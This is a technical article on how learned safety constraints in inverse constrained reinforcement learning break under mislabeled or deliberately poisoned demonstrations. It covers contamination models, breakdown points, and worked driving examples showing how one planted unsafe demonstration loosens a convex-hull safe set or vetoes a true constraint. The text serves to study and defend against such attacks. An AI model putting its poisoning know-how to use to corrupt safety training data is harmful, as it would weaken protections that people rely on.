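# How robust are learned safety constraints to poisoned or mislabeled demonstrations?

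## Learning constraints from examples, and what can be wrong with the examples

Constraint learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of acceptable behaviour to infer what a system must not do. The usual example is driving. Human drivers keep to an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) lists traffic, the rules of the road, weather and social norms as factors that affect both limits. A self-driving car that shares the road with these drivers needs roughly the same limits, and can learn them from records of people driving. If hundreds of drivers stay at least 20 metres behind the car in front, although driving closer would save them time, then 20 metres is probably near the limit they respect. A few recordings of tailgaters can lower that estimate, and with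 some inference methods one is enough.

Safety limits are hard to write by hand because the right limit depends on conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) gives the example of a motorway merge, where a small gap is safe in good weather with slow, dense traffic, but a much larger one is needed in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic. Engineers still have no good way to write such rules out in full, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) cites this difficulty as its reason for learning constraints instead. A learned constraint can also be applied to a task that nobody demonstrated. For example, drivers turning left and drivers turning right have different goals but keep the same distance from other cars. *Learning Safety Constraints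 from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen et al., 2024) infers these shared limits from their demonstrations and applies them to a car going straight on.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a common approach, infers constraints in rounds. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this on a small grid where the aim is to reach a goal square by the shortest path. The program computes its best path under the constraints found so far and compares it with the demonstrator's. If its path crosses a region that the demonstrator avoided, it marks that region as forbidden and computes again, until the two paths match. The evidence for a constraint is therefore that no demonstrator entered a region that would have shortened the path.

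This reasoning assumes that the demonstrators respected the constraint, as does most of the field. Zhang and colleagues start with expert trajectories that satisfy the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, start with trajectories that carry out a task safely, and Lindner and colleagues start with a set of safe policies. Liu and colleagues, however, acknowledge in their driving benchmark that expert data are noisy in practice and that nobody can guarantee that every trajectory obeys the constraint.

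### Constraints, costs and features

A *demonstration* is a recorded example given to a learner as acceptable behaviour. It can be a single trajectory, a whole policy (a rule for choosing actions), or, for a language model, a prompt with its answer. A *constraint* is a limit on behaviour that must hold whatever the task or reward, and the *safe set* consists of the behaviours that satisfy every constraint. The learner estimates the safe set without ever observing it, and this estimate is the *learned safe set*. The danger lies in behaviours in the learned safe set that violate a constraint.

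The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each time step t the system is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t, which together determine the chances of each next state. The step earns a reward r(s_t, a_t). It also incurs costs c_1, …, c_n, one for each thing that needs limiting, and each cost has a threshold ξ_j. Under a policy π the expected total of cost j is

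J_j(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_j(s_t, a_t) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The problem is to earn as much expected reward as possible while keeping J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j for every j. The safe set is then {π : J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j for all j}. Rewards do not appear in it, which is why it can carry over from one task to another.

To learn such a set from examples one needs a way to compare policies. Lindner and colleagues describe each step by d measured features f(s, a), each between 0 and 1, and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of them, c_j = φ_j · f. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features:

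f(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t f(s_t, a_t) ].

It follows that J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π). Each policy is represented by a point f(π) in d-dimensional space, and each constraint sets a flat boundary with the permitted points on one side.

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and there are two features. One equals 1 whenever the car is over the speed limit, and the other equals 1 whenever its gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres. Each feature is also a cost, with threshold 3. Driver A speeds in the first two steps and tailgates in the third, so her feature expectations are (1 + 0.9, 0.81) = (1.9, 0.81). She is safe because both are below 3. Driver B never tailgates but speeds in the first four steps, so his speeding total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439, which is over the threshold. A car that speeds forever reaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the largest possible total.

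Suppose a third driver tosses a coin before each trip and drives either like A or like B. Her expected speeding total is about 2.67, so her policy is safe, although half of her recorded trips look exactly like B's. A single recording, whether over or under the threshold, therefore doesn't prove whether a policy is safe. This complication arises with *soft* constraints, where the threshold is above the lowest achievable cost. With a *hard* constraint, the threshold equals that lowest cost, usually zero, so a policy is unsafe if it has any positive probability of taking even one violating step.

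### How a demonstration goes bad

The simplest error is an unsafe run recorded as safe, either because the person checking the footage overlooked a near miss or because nobody checked. A demonstration wrongly labeled by accident is called *mislabeled*, and whether its label is wrong depends on the constraint. For example, the driving benchmark of Liu and colleagues uses HighD, a collection of real vehicle tracks from German motorways. They first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the legal limits in most countries, but in many scenarios the recorded car was already going faster than 35 when the scenario began. They settled on 40 metres per second (144 km/h). The same track can therefore be a safe demonstration for one limit and a mislabeled one for another.

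The benchmark's designers used artificial drivers as experts instead of the human drivers, because nobody knows which constraints the humans were obeying. They trained the artificial drivers on limits they had chosen themselves and discarded every trajectory that broke one. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that these limits were arbitrary, and that even an expert agent trained with full knowledge of them cannot eliminate violations. Screening each trajectory against the true constraint gives clean data, but it requires already knowing the constraint that is supposed to be learned.

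A competent demonstrator who knows the limit can still break it by mistake, and the recording then accurately shows a violation. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) mentions accidents and hard cases, such as a difficult medical diagnosis. Slips often take up only a few steps of an otherwise good run, so discarding the run also discards a lot of sound evidence. They also cluster where the task is difficult, which is often where the constraint matters most.

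A *poisoned* demonstration is one that an adversary has chosen to change what the learner infers. Liu, Tang and colleagues also allow for a recorder who may contaminate data on purpose, even when the expert behaved perfectly. A poisoned example doesn't have to look unusual. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that when data has many features, bad points can shift an average considerably without any single one standing out.

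Finally, a safe run may be labeled "unsafe". A learner that uses only approved runs then loses one data point. The error does more harm if the learner also trains on rejected runs, because the label is then evidence that harmless behavior is unsafe.

The direction of the error matters more than its cause. Recording an unsafe run as safe enlarges the learned safe set and loosens the constraint. The reverse error shrinks the set and tightens the constraint. Tightening mostly just reduces performance, but an over-tight limit on one danger can also push a system into another. In the HighD experiments, Liu and colleagues required an agent to keep a 60-metre gap, which is two seconds at the average speed of about 30 metres per second, and the car frequently drove off the road to maintain it.

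### Who corrupts the data, and what they know

Statisticians who study estimation from bad data use several *contamination models*. Each is defined by the contamination fraction ε, which is the share of the data that is bad, and by what the source of the bad data can know and change.

Huber's model, from 1964, is the oldest of those in common use. Each data point comes independently from the mixture

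(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of good data and Q is any distribution whatever. Whoever picks Q does so without seeing the sample. The model fits a faulty speed sensor, a careless annotator, or a steady proportion of reckless drivers on the road. It also covers an attacker who commits in advance to one dangerous manoeuvre and repeats it. Low values of ε offer little comfort to a method that needs every demonstration to be safe: at ε = 0.01, a set of 100 demonstrations is entirely clean with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

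Strong contamination is the harshest of the commonly used models. An adversary inspects an entire sample of n good points, removes up to εn of them, and puts arbitrary points in their place. The adversary would most likely be an insider with write access to the stored data, or an intruder who has obtained it. Liu and colleagues use this model to define corrupted demonstrations in imitation learning, where an adversary picks any fraction ε < 0.5 of the recorded state–action pairs and overwrites them at will. Restricting ε to less than half makes sense because a bad majority could be made to look like the good data. Even below half, there are limits on how well any learner can do.

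Most outsiders can add data to a training set but cannot delete any. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines an adversary who sees n − ⌊εn⌋ genuine points and adds ⌊εn⌋ more before the set is shuffled. With 90 genuine demonstrations and ε = 0.1, the adversary adds 10. According to *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), the security literature commonly calls this data poisoning. An example is a stranger who uploads driving clips to an open collection, or who publishes text that a company later gathers for training. The 2026 paper also defines an adversary who can only delete points. If a learner's safe set grows with every approved run, deletion can only tighten the constraint, so this adversary mainly threatens the learner's usefulness.

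Random label flips are milder. Each run has a true label y, safe or unsafe, and the recorded label ỹ is wrong with the same probability whatever the run x contains:

P(ỹ ≠ y | x) = ε.

The flip model describes a tired annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies a similar model, in which an arbitrary value replaces a numerical response with probability ε, and identifies as a drawback that the corruption cannot depend on the input. The flip model also omits this dependence, although real annotators probably err far more often on a car doing 41 metres per second than on one doing 60.

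When most runs are safe, flipping both labels at the same rate corrupts the set marked "unsafe" far more than the set marked "safe". Suppose 950 of 1,000 runs are safe and 2% of the labels are flipped at random. On average, the "safe" set then holds 931 safe runs and 1 unsafe one, so about 0.1% of it is wrong. The "unsafe" set holds 49 unsafe runs and 19 safe ones, so about 28% of it is wrong. A learner that relies on the runs marked "unsafe" will therefore tend to become too strict. An adversary would instead put all the errors in the "safe" set by labeling unsafe runs as safe.

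*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that adversaries who see the data before corrupting it are equivalent to those who do not, whether they add, delete or replace examples. This result concerns which problems some algorithm can solve, and a particular algorithm may fare quite differently against the two. The 2021 paper on adaptivity describes a case in which, as the sample grows, an adversary who has not seen it can barely affect an algorithm's output, while one who has can change the output completely. It is therefore prudent for someone with a fixed learner and forty demonstrations to assume that a deliberate attacker has seen the data.

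Any value of ε also needs a unit. Liu and colleagues count trajectories that contain a violation, Liu, Tang and colleagues count state–action pairs, and the natural unit in Lindner and colleagues' setting is a whole policy. If 20 out of 100 trajectories, each 1,000 steps long, contain one bad step apiece, ε is 20% by trajectory but 0.02% by state–action pair. A guarantee against 10% corruption measured in one unit may therefore mean almost nothing in the other. Steps within a trajectory also depend on one another, so theorems that assume independent samples do not automatically apply to them.

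### The breakdown point

To compare learners one wants a single number for how much corruption each can take. Robust statistics has had one for more than half a century. Hampel introduced the *breakdown point* in 1968 for estimates of location, such as an average. In Huber's approach to robustness it became a matter of how far one can move away from a distribution before the estimate stops being bounded. Donoho in 1982, and Donoho and Huber in 1983, supplied the version for finite samples that most people now use. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, who recount this history, state it as follows. Let T be an estimator, x a sample of n points, and D a distance between estimates. The replacement breakdown point is

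(1/n) · min{ k : sup D(T(x), T(x′)) = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over all samples x′ that differ from x in at most k points. In words, it is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. The addition form leaves the original points alone and counts newcomers. Nagy and Dvořák (2019), in *Illumination Depth*, write it as the smallest m/(n + m) for which m added points can move the estimate without bound. Replacement matches the insider, addition the stranger with an upload button.

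Five drivers have top speeds of 31, 33, 34, 36 and 38 metres per second, with a mean of 34.4 and a median of 34. Replacing the 38 with 1,000 raises the mean to 226.8 but leaves the median at 34. A larger false value would raise the mean further, without limit, so the mean has a replacement breakdown point of 1/5 and an addition breakdown point of 1/6. With two replacements, an attacker can shift the median most by swapping the two lowest speeds for enormous ones. The median is then 38, which is still a speed that an honest driver reached. Three replacements can shift the median without limit, so its replacement breakdown point is 3/5, in agreement with the general formula ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n. Adding four false values keeps the median within the range of the honest speeds, but adding five can shift it without limit, so its addition breakdown point is 5/10, or one half.

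A learner that sets the speed limit at the highest speed anyone demonstrated is using neither of these. It is using the sample maximum, and one bad point moves that anywhere upward. On the breakdown scale the maximum ties with the mean at 1/5, but the tie is misleading. Suppose that no car can exceed 60 metres per second. One false value of 60 in place of the 38 lifts the mean from 34.4 to 38.8 and the maximum from 38 to 60. With 500 drivers in similar proportions, a single false 60 shifts the mean by less than 0.06, whereas the maximum still goes all the way. The fragility also runs in one direction only. Adding points can never lower the maximum, and to bring it below 31 an attacker would have to replace all five. This estimator is weak on precisely the side that loosens the constraint. (For a minimum gap the same is true of the sample minimum.)

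The cap of 60 shows a problem with the definition. "Arbitrarily far" makes sense only if there is no limit to how far apart estimates can be, and Davies and Gather discuss the problem that arises when the space of possible answers is compact, that is, closed and bounded. Safe sets have this problem because, with features between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, no coordinate of the feature expectations exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example above. Under a literal reading of the definition, a learner that permits everything would never break down. One could choose a distance that grows to infinity near the edge of the space, but Davies and Gather give a time-series example in which two parameter values are very far apart by such a measure, yet a sample of 100 observations hardly distinguishes them.

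A better fix is to define "as bad as possible" in terms of safety. Let W be the largest amount by which any reachable policy exceeds any threshold, or the maximum of J_j(π) − ξ_j over all reachable policies and all cost functions. In the two-feature example, if the car can speed forever, W = 10 − 3 = 7. The breakdown point of a constraint learner is then the smallest share of bad demonstrations that can make its learned safe set include a policy with excess W. This stays close to Donoho and Huber's definition, because at breakdown the data no longer limit how unsafe a policy the learned set can include.

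A learner may allow some very dangerous driving well before it allows the worst, so the largest excess cost at each value of ε is worth knowing as well as the breakdown point. The definition also ignores the opposite failure, where the learned safe set shrinks until nothing useful remains. Estimates of spread can collapse in a similar way, and their breakdown point can depend heavily on the clean data. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of them equal to 1.3, for which changing one more value to 1.3 reduces the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) to zero. Its breakdown point at that sample is 1/11, but for eleven distinct numbers it would be 5/11. A breakdown point therefore describes a learner together with a particular set of demonstrations.

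The safety version gives 1/n for the rule that takes the highest demonstrated speed as the limit, because a single recording of a car at full speed makes the rule allow full speed. With several features, the counterpart of the maximum is the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the points. Nagy and Dvořák note that a single added observation can dislocate it.

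## How one bad demonstration enlarges a convex safe set

CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning) uses the convex hull of the demonstrations as its learned safe set. Lindner and colleagues designed it to work without knowledge of the demonstrators' goals or a model of how the environment responds to actions. They also proved that the policies it permits are safe, and the proof is short enough to see exactly where a bad demonstration would break it.

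### From demonstrations to an inferred CMDP

The first step turns each demonstrator into a point. For every recorded trajectory of demonstrator i, the learner adds up the discounted features, and it then averages these totals over all of his trajectories. The average estimates f(π_i), the feature expectations of his policy π_i. With k demonstrators there are k points in d-dimensional space, and the learned safe set is their convex hull,

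{ Σ_i λ_i f(π_i) : λ_i ≥ 0, Σ_i λ_i = 1 }.

In the environment where the demonstrators acted, every point in the hull corresponds to some policy. One such policy picks demonstrator i with probability λ_i at the start and copies that demonstrator throughout. The driver who tossed a coin before each trip did this with weights of one half, so her point lies midway between A's and B's.

The second step describes the same hull by its flat faces, as the set of points x with Ax ≤ b. Substituting f(π) for x turns each row, a_m · x ≤ b_m, into an ordinary CMDP constraint with a per-step cost of a_m · f(s, a) and a threshold of b_m. Together these constraints make up the inferred CMDP. For a new task with its own reward, the learner maximises that reward in the inferred CMDP, using any standard algorithm for constrained problems.

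Suppose three drivers are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), where x measures speeding and y measures tailgating. The faces of their hull are x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 4. Features are never negative, so only x + y ≤ 4 restricts anything. If the drivers had been at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3), however, the inferred CMDP would include x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. A car would then have to speed and tailgate a little, because every driver did both. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call the hull a worst-case constraint because it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe. They warn that performance on new tasks may be highly suboptimal.

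### The guarantee, and the line that needs safe demonstrations

The central theorem is that every policy in the hull is safe. The proof takes three lines:

1. Costs are linear in the features, so if f(π) = Σ_i λ_i f(π_i), then J_j(π) = Σ_i λ_i J_j(π_i) for every cost j.
2. Every demonstrator is safe, so J_j(π_i) ≤ ξ_j for every i and j.
3. Therefore J_j(π) ≤ Σ_i λ_i ξ_j = ξ_j.

The true safe set is convex, so mixtures of safe policies are safe. The argument doesn't use the true costs or thresholds, and the demonstrators don't need to be good at their tasks. It also doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so it still holds when we apply the learned constraint to a new environment with the same features, costs and thresholds. Only line 2 uses the assumption that the demonstrations are safe, and it requires all of them to be safe.

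Suppose line 2 fails for one demonstrator, number b, whose cost is ξ_j + e, while everyone else stays within the threshold. Line 3 then gives only

J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j + λ_b e.

The optimiser chooses the weight λ_b afterwards to earn as much reward as possible, and it can set λ_b = 1. The largest excess cost in the hull is therefore e, the excess cost of the bad demonstration, however many good ones there are. If λ_b were instead the bad demonstrator's share of the data, one bad demonstrator among 200 could add at most e/200.

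Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in gridworlds, where an agent moves from square to square, and in a driving simulation with several constraints. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe, even when the researchers transferred the learned constraints to different tasks and environments. The competing methods, which use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the demonstrators' reward, often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies. CoCoRL did not need much data to be safe, because even a tiny hull of safe points contains only safe policies, but it took roughly 200 demonstrations to make the hull large enough to include policies with high return.

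Every demonstration in these experiments was synthetic and safe. The results therefore support the theorem where its premise holds, but provide no evidence about what happens when a demonstration is unsafe. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption of safe demonstrations as the main limitation of their method.

### A worked example

The drivers are still at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), with γ = 0.9, so each coordinate can range from 0 to 10. The true constraint is x + y ≤ 4. The three drivers happen to be at the corners of the safe set, so the learner recovers the constraint without error.

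Now somebody adds a fourth driver at (9, 9) and records him as safe. He speeds and tailgates at every step except the first, and his cost is 18. The hull becomes a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (9, 9) and (0, 4). The face x + y ≤ 4 has disappeared, and two new ones have replaced it:

9x − 5y ≤ 36 and 9y − 5x ≤ 36.

The area of the learned safe set has grown from 8 to 36, and 28 of those 36 units are unsafe. Nobody demonstrated the behaviour between the old boundary and the new corner, such as (5, 5), which mixes the bad driver's behaviour with that of the good drivers.

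Suppose the next task is an urgent delivery, with a reward of x + y because speeding and tailgating both save time. A linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner of such a region. The corners here earn 0, 4, 4 and 18, so the optimiser picks (9, 9), at 4.5 times the permitted cost. Adding a million more safe drivers would not change this, because their points would all fall inside the original triangle, which the hull already contains.

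The reward doesn't have to favour both features. With a reward of w₁x + w₂y and w₁ > 0, the bad corner scores higher than (4, 0) whenever w₂ > −(5/9)w₁. For example, a task that rewards speeding and penalises tailgating at half the rate still leads to (9, 9), because the extra speeding outweighs the penalty. About 41% of possible directions for (w₁, w₂) lead to the bad corner. The rest lead to the same policy as before the corruption, so a developer who tested only those tasks would see nothing wrong.

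An adversary could do slightly more damage with a point at (10, 10), if the car can speed and tailgate at every step. That single point produces an excess of 16, the largest possible, so the breakdown point of the hull is 1/n, as it was for the highest demonstrated speed. Honest errors are often much milder. If a checker passes a driver at (2.5, 2), with a cost of 4.5, the worst policy in the hull exceeds the limit by only 0.5. With this method, the damage depends almost entirely on how bad the worst demonstration is and hardly at all on how many are bad.

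### Why more demonstrations can make it worse

Adding clean demonstrations expands the hull towards the true safe set from the inside, without ever crossing its boundary. If the data are contaminated, the hull also expands towards every kind of bad behaviour that has some chance of being recorded. Later good demonstrations cannot undo this, because adding points never shrinks a hull.

Suppose each demonstration independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The probability that at least one of n is unsafe is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 18% for 20 demonstrations and passes one half at 69. For 200 demonstrations, the number that CoCoRL needed for a high return, it is about 87%. For a 95% chance that all 200 are safe, the error rate could be at most about 1 in 3,900. A small collection is more likely to be free of unsafe demonstrations, but its hull is too small to be useful.

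For human driving, 1% looks optimistic. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) used the Waymo Open Motion dataset to measure how closely drivers in six American cities followed two rules. Only a little over half of the drivers strictly kept to the three-second rule, which requires staying at least three seconds' travel behind the car ahead. Drivers strictly obeyed speed limits a little over 60% of the time, excluding cars moving well below the limit. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that drivers in a German recording failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time. That figure depends on how "safe" is defined. The paper allows for a one-second reaction time and reports many more violations than earlier work that left reaction time out.

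These percentages are not contamination fractions for CoCoRL. A driver who occasionally follows too closely may still satisfy a soft constraint, whereas under a hard one nearly half of the Waymo drivers would be bad demonstrators. Most of the violations were also small, so a hull built from such data would mostly be a little too permissive. Almost 80% of drivers kept, on average, at least three quarters of the three-second distance, and hardly any exceeded a speed limit by more than a third.

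When Bogdoll and colleagues plotted scores for how well drivers kept their distance, the counts fell towards the worst scores and then rose again at the very bottom. They traced this rise to perception errors in the dataset, mostly vehicles whose detected outlines overlapped. Such errors barely change an average over 14 million data points, but a single false gap of nearly zero would expand a convex hull to include driving bumper to bumper as acceptable, even though no driver had done it.

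### Adding the farthest point first

A shortcut in the algorithm makes this worse. Quickhull, the usual way to compute a hull exactly, soon becomes too slow as the number of features rises. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) gives its running time as growing like N^⌊d/2⌋ for N points in d dimensions. With 200 points and ten features, N^⌊d/2⌋ is 200⁵, or 320 billion. Lindner and colleagues therefore also describe a greedy version, which starts with a small hull, repeatedly adds the demonstration farthest from it, and can stop once the remaining points are close enough. If every demonstration is safe, stopping early is harmless, because the partial hull lies inside the full one.

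Suppose the greedy version in the worked example starts from (0, 0) and stops when every remaining point is within 3 of the hull. Without the bad driver, it adds (4, 0) and then (0, 4), and recovers the whole triangle. With the bad driver included, it first adds (9, 9), which is 12.7 away, and the hull becomes the line segment from (0, 0) to (9, 9). The good drivers at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each 2.8 from this segment, so the procedure stops, having kept the one bad demonstration and left out two of the three good ones.

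This problem is well known in k-center clustering, where the aim is to choose k centres so that no data point is far from its nearest centre. A standard method repeatedly adds the point farthest from the centres already chosen. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) warns that this point "is very likely to be an outlier", so choosing it can make the result arbitrarily bad. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) restricts its choice of centres to a smaller group of points for the same reason.

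The remedy in the 2019 paper is to draw a small random sample from a larger set of faraway points, so that at least one is probably genuine. This works for clustering because a few extra centres do little harm. It would not fix a convex hull, because including a genuine corner does not remove the area added by a bad one. The repair has to change what the learned set may include, either by trimming the hull to regions that several demonstrations support or by fitting a boundary that can leave some demonstrations outside, such as one made from one-class trees.

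When Chen and colleagues adapted CoCoRL's idea to language models, they abandoned the exact hull to save computing time, not to handle bad data. They train the faces of the safe region on examples labeled safe or unsafe. An example labeled safe may end up outside a face, at a penalty that grows with its distance from it, so many correct labels can outweigh a wrong one. However, a wrongly labeled example that is far enough away can still move the face a lot. The three-line proof no longer applies to the trained region, which classified between 84% and 91% of test examples correctly on three language models.

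### Bad trajectories and bad demonstrators

So far each bad point has been a whole demonstrator. A bad trajectory does much less damage if it belongs to a demonstrator who supplied many good ones, because CoCoRL averages them before it builds the hull. Since no feature total exceeds 1/(1 − γ), replacing one trajectory out of n shifts each coordinate of the demonstrator's point by at most

1/(n(1 − γ)).

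With γ = 0.9 and n = 100, the shift is at most 0.1. A driver at (4, 0) could move no farther than (4.1, 0.1), where the cost is 4.2 instead of 4. The worst excess in the hull would be 0.2, compared with 14 for the driver at (9, 9).

The same number of bad trajectories can thus do very different amounts of harm, depending on how they are spread across drivers. Suppose 20 drivers provide 100 trajectories each, and 100 of the 2,000 trajectories (5%) are bad. If every driver has five bad ones, no coordinate shifts by more than 0.5, so the worst excess is at most 1. If all 100 belong to one driver, his point can be at (10, 10), with an excess of 16. An attacker who can corrupt a fixed number of trajectories therefore does more harm by taking over one demonstrator completely than by spreading them across many. Honest errors follow the same pattern. A careful driver's good trajectories dilute his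 occasional slip, but a habitual tailgater mislabeled as safe does more harm because other drivers' data doesn't dilute his.

Lindner and colleagues also use the same bound on one trajectory's influence to limit the error in the hull's points, which are estimates because feature expectations are not observed directly. They prove that if each demonstrator supplies enough trajectories, then with high probability the policies in the estimated hull exceed the thresholds by at most a small amount. This result still assumes that the demonstrators are safe.

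The protection disappears when n = 1, because the bound is then 10, the full range of the feature. Traffic recordings are often close to this case, since a 20-second clip contains only one short trajectory for each car. With so little data, even safe demonstrators can produce an unsafe hull. The coin-tossing driver's policy is safe, but if the only recording of her comes from a day when she drove like B, her data adds B's point to the hull, and that point is over the speeding threshold. Averaging different drivers together would give more trajectories per point, but it would also shrink the hull by removing the differences between drivers, leaving a single point if all of them were averaged.

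Dilution also works only for limits on expected totals. Zhang and colleagues study hard constraints that apply at every step. When they know the form of the limit and need only its value, their procedure considers only values that every demonstrated step satisfies. In one test, a simulated running robot had to keep its position on a track at −3 or above, and the procedure estimated the limit as −2.98 from a single clean trajectory. One step at −8 in that trajectory would have forced the procedure to rule out every value above −8, even if all the other steps had stayed above −3.

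## How a single violation can delete a constraint, and how softer inference resists

The procedure that a single step at −8 misled starts with a list of possible constraints and discards every one that some demonstration breaks. Several other methods for learning hard constraints also work by elimination. A bad demonstration can make these methods discard the true constraint, whereas a convex hull expands to include the demonstration.

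### Maximum likelihood and the veto

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of the environment that leaves out the unknown constraints, and from a known reward, such as arriving early. They assume that a demonstrator picks a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is its total reward, so good trajectories are common and poor ones rare. A constraint C makes some trajectories impossible and leaves the rest to share the probability. A set D of N independent demonstrations then has probability

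P(D | C) = Z(C)^(−N) · Π_i e^R(ξ_i) · 1[ξ_i satisfies C].

Here Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all trajectories that satisfy C, and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

When every demonstration satisfies C, the indicators are all 1 and the likelihood depends on C only through Z(C). The most likely constraint is then the one with the smallest Z(C), which is the one an unconstrained agent would be most likely to break. If an unconstrained agent breaks C during a run with probability q, then Z(C) is (1 − q) times its unconstrained value, and N clean demonstrations are (1 − q)^(−N) times as probable under C as under no constraint. With q = 0.2 and N = 50, that factor is about 70,000.

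Now suppose that one of the 50 demonstrators enters the forbidden region. The other 49 still favour C by a factor of about 56,000, but the one violation makes the overall likelihood under C zero. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* that this is lower than the likelihood under no constraint. One violation therefore rules out a true constraint, whatever the other demonstrators did. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs every demonstration to respect a constraint perfectly, and that otherwise it may learn a less restrictive set.

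How much a single violation deletes depends on which constraints are candidates. Scobee and Sastry consider bans on a single state, a single action or a single feature. Their algorithm adds bans one at a time, most likely first, and stops when another ban would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. If "never exceed the speed limit" is a candidate, one recording of a speeding car deletes the whole rule. If the candidates are squares on a map, a violation deletes only the squares it crosses. Those squares form an unbroken path from the start to the goal, so the forbidden shortcut stays open no matter how many neighbouring squares the algorithm bans afterwards.

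The method works well when demonstrators obey the constraints. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the bans it inferred agreed with the true ones, although it missed some. Scobee and Sastry then applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also added three spurious bans. Neither test measured the effect of violations.

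When actions have uncertain results, even a careful demonstrator can land in a forbidden state. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, therefore limit the probability of moving into a dangerous state at any step. An accidental violation then no longer rules out the constraint, as long as the chosen action carried little risk. However, their method sets the limit for each state to the highest risk that any demonstrator accepted (or a fixed floor, if that is higher), so the limit again depends on a sample maximum. In their test grid, a move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and otherwise in one of the other seven directions at random. Demonstrators who pass beside a hazard accept a risk of about 1.4%. A single demonstrator who steers straight at it accepts a risk of 90%, which would raise the limit to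 90% and permit everyone to do the same. The published experiment held the limit at 25%, so it did not test this estimate.

Even a safe demonstration can rule out a constraint if the state space is divided coarsely. Stocking and colleagues extend the method to continuous motion, such as a swinging pendulum, by dividing the space of positions and speeds into cells. If a cell lies only partly inside the forbidden region, a demonstrator who crosses the part outside it eliminates the whole cell as a possible constraint without breaking any rule. But in one test where the true region did not line up with the cells, the two most likely cells still coincided well with it after five demonstrations.

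### Vetoes in an integer program

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, eliminate possibilities without using probabilities. They divide the space into cells and give each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For each demonstration, they generate other trajectories that would have done the same task at a lower cost. If the demonstrator was efficient, each of these cheaper trajectories must break some constraint. The learner then looks for values that satisfy two kinds of condition:

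- for every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0;
- for every cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

This is an integer program, a search for whole-number values that satisfy a list of linear conditions. On a 5-by-5 grid, which has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe regions, four demonstrations and the better-scoring trajectories narrowed the possibilities to three.

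A single violation recorded as safe can both remove a true constraint and add a false one. Suppose a driver goes around a pond, although a shorter route would have crossed cell A, which is the pond, and cell B, which is dry ground that nobody has driven on. Since the driver avoided the shorter route, at least one of the two cells must be forbidden, so O(A) + O(B) ≥ 1. If a second driver then crosses A by mistake and somebody records the run as safe, O(A) must be 0. The program can then satisfy the first condition only by setting O(B) = 1, which marks the dry ground as forbidden.

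If a third driver had crossed B safely, O(B) would also have to be 0, and the program would have no solution. The lack of a solution is a useful warning that neither the hull nor the likelihood method provides, but it doesn't identify the bad demonstration. It could also mean that the first driver took an inefficient route.

Chou and colleagues offer a softer version for inefficient drivers, in which O(z) is a probability. They tested it on people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if its cost was less than 90% of the human's, and as less likely to be unsafe the closer the two costs were. This softens only the condition on lower-cost trajectories. The sum over a demonstration's cells must still be exactly 0, so the demonstration's veto is as strong as before.

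### Allowing for error with Bayes' rule

The veto comes from assuming that a demonstrator bound by the constraint has no chance whatever of breaking it. Suppose instead that such a demonstrator appears to break it in a share δ of runs, whether through a slip, a faulty sensor or a wrong label. An unconstrained demonstrator breaks it in a share q, as before. If k out of N runs contain a violation and the prior probability of the constraint is p, Bayes' rule gives

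P(C | k) = p·δ^k(1 − δ)^(N−k) / [ p·δ^k(1 − δ)^(N−k) + (1 − p)·q^k(1 − q)^(N−k) ].

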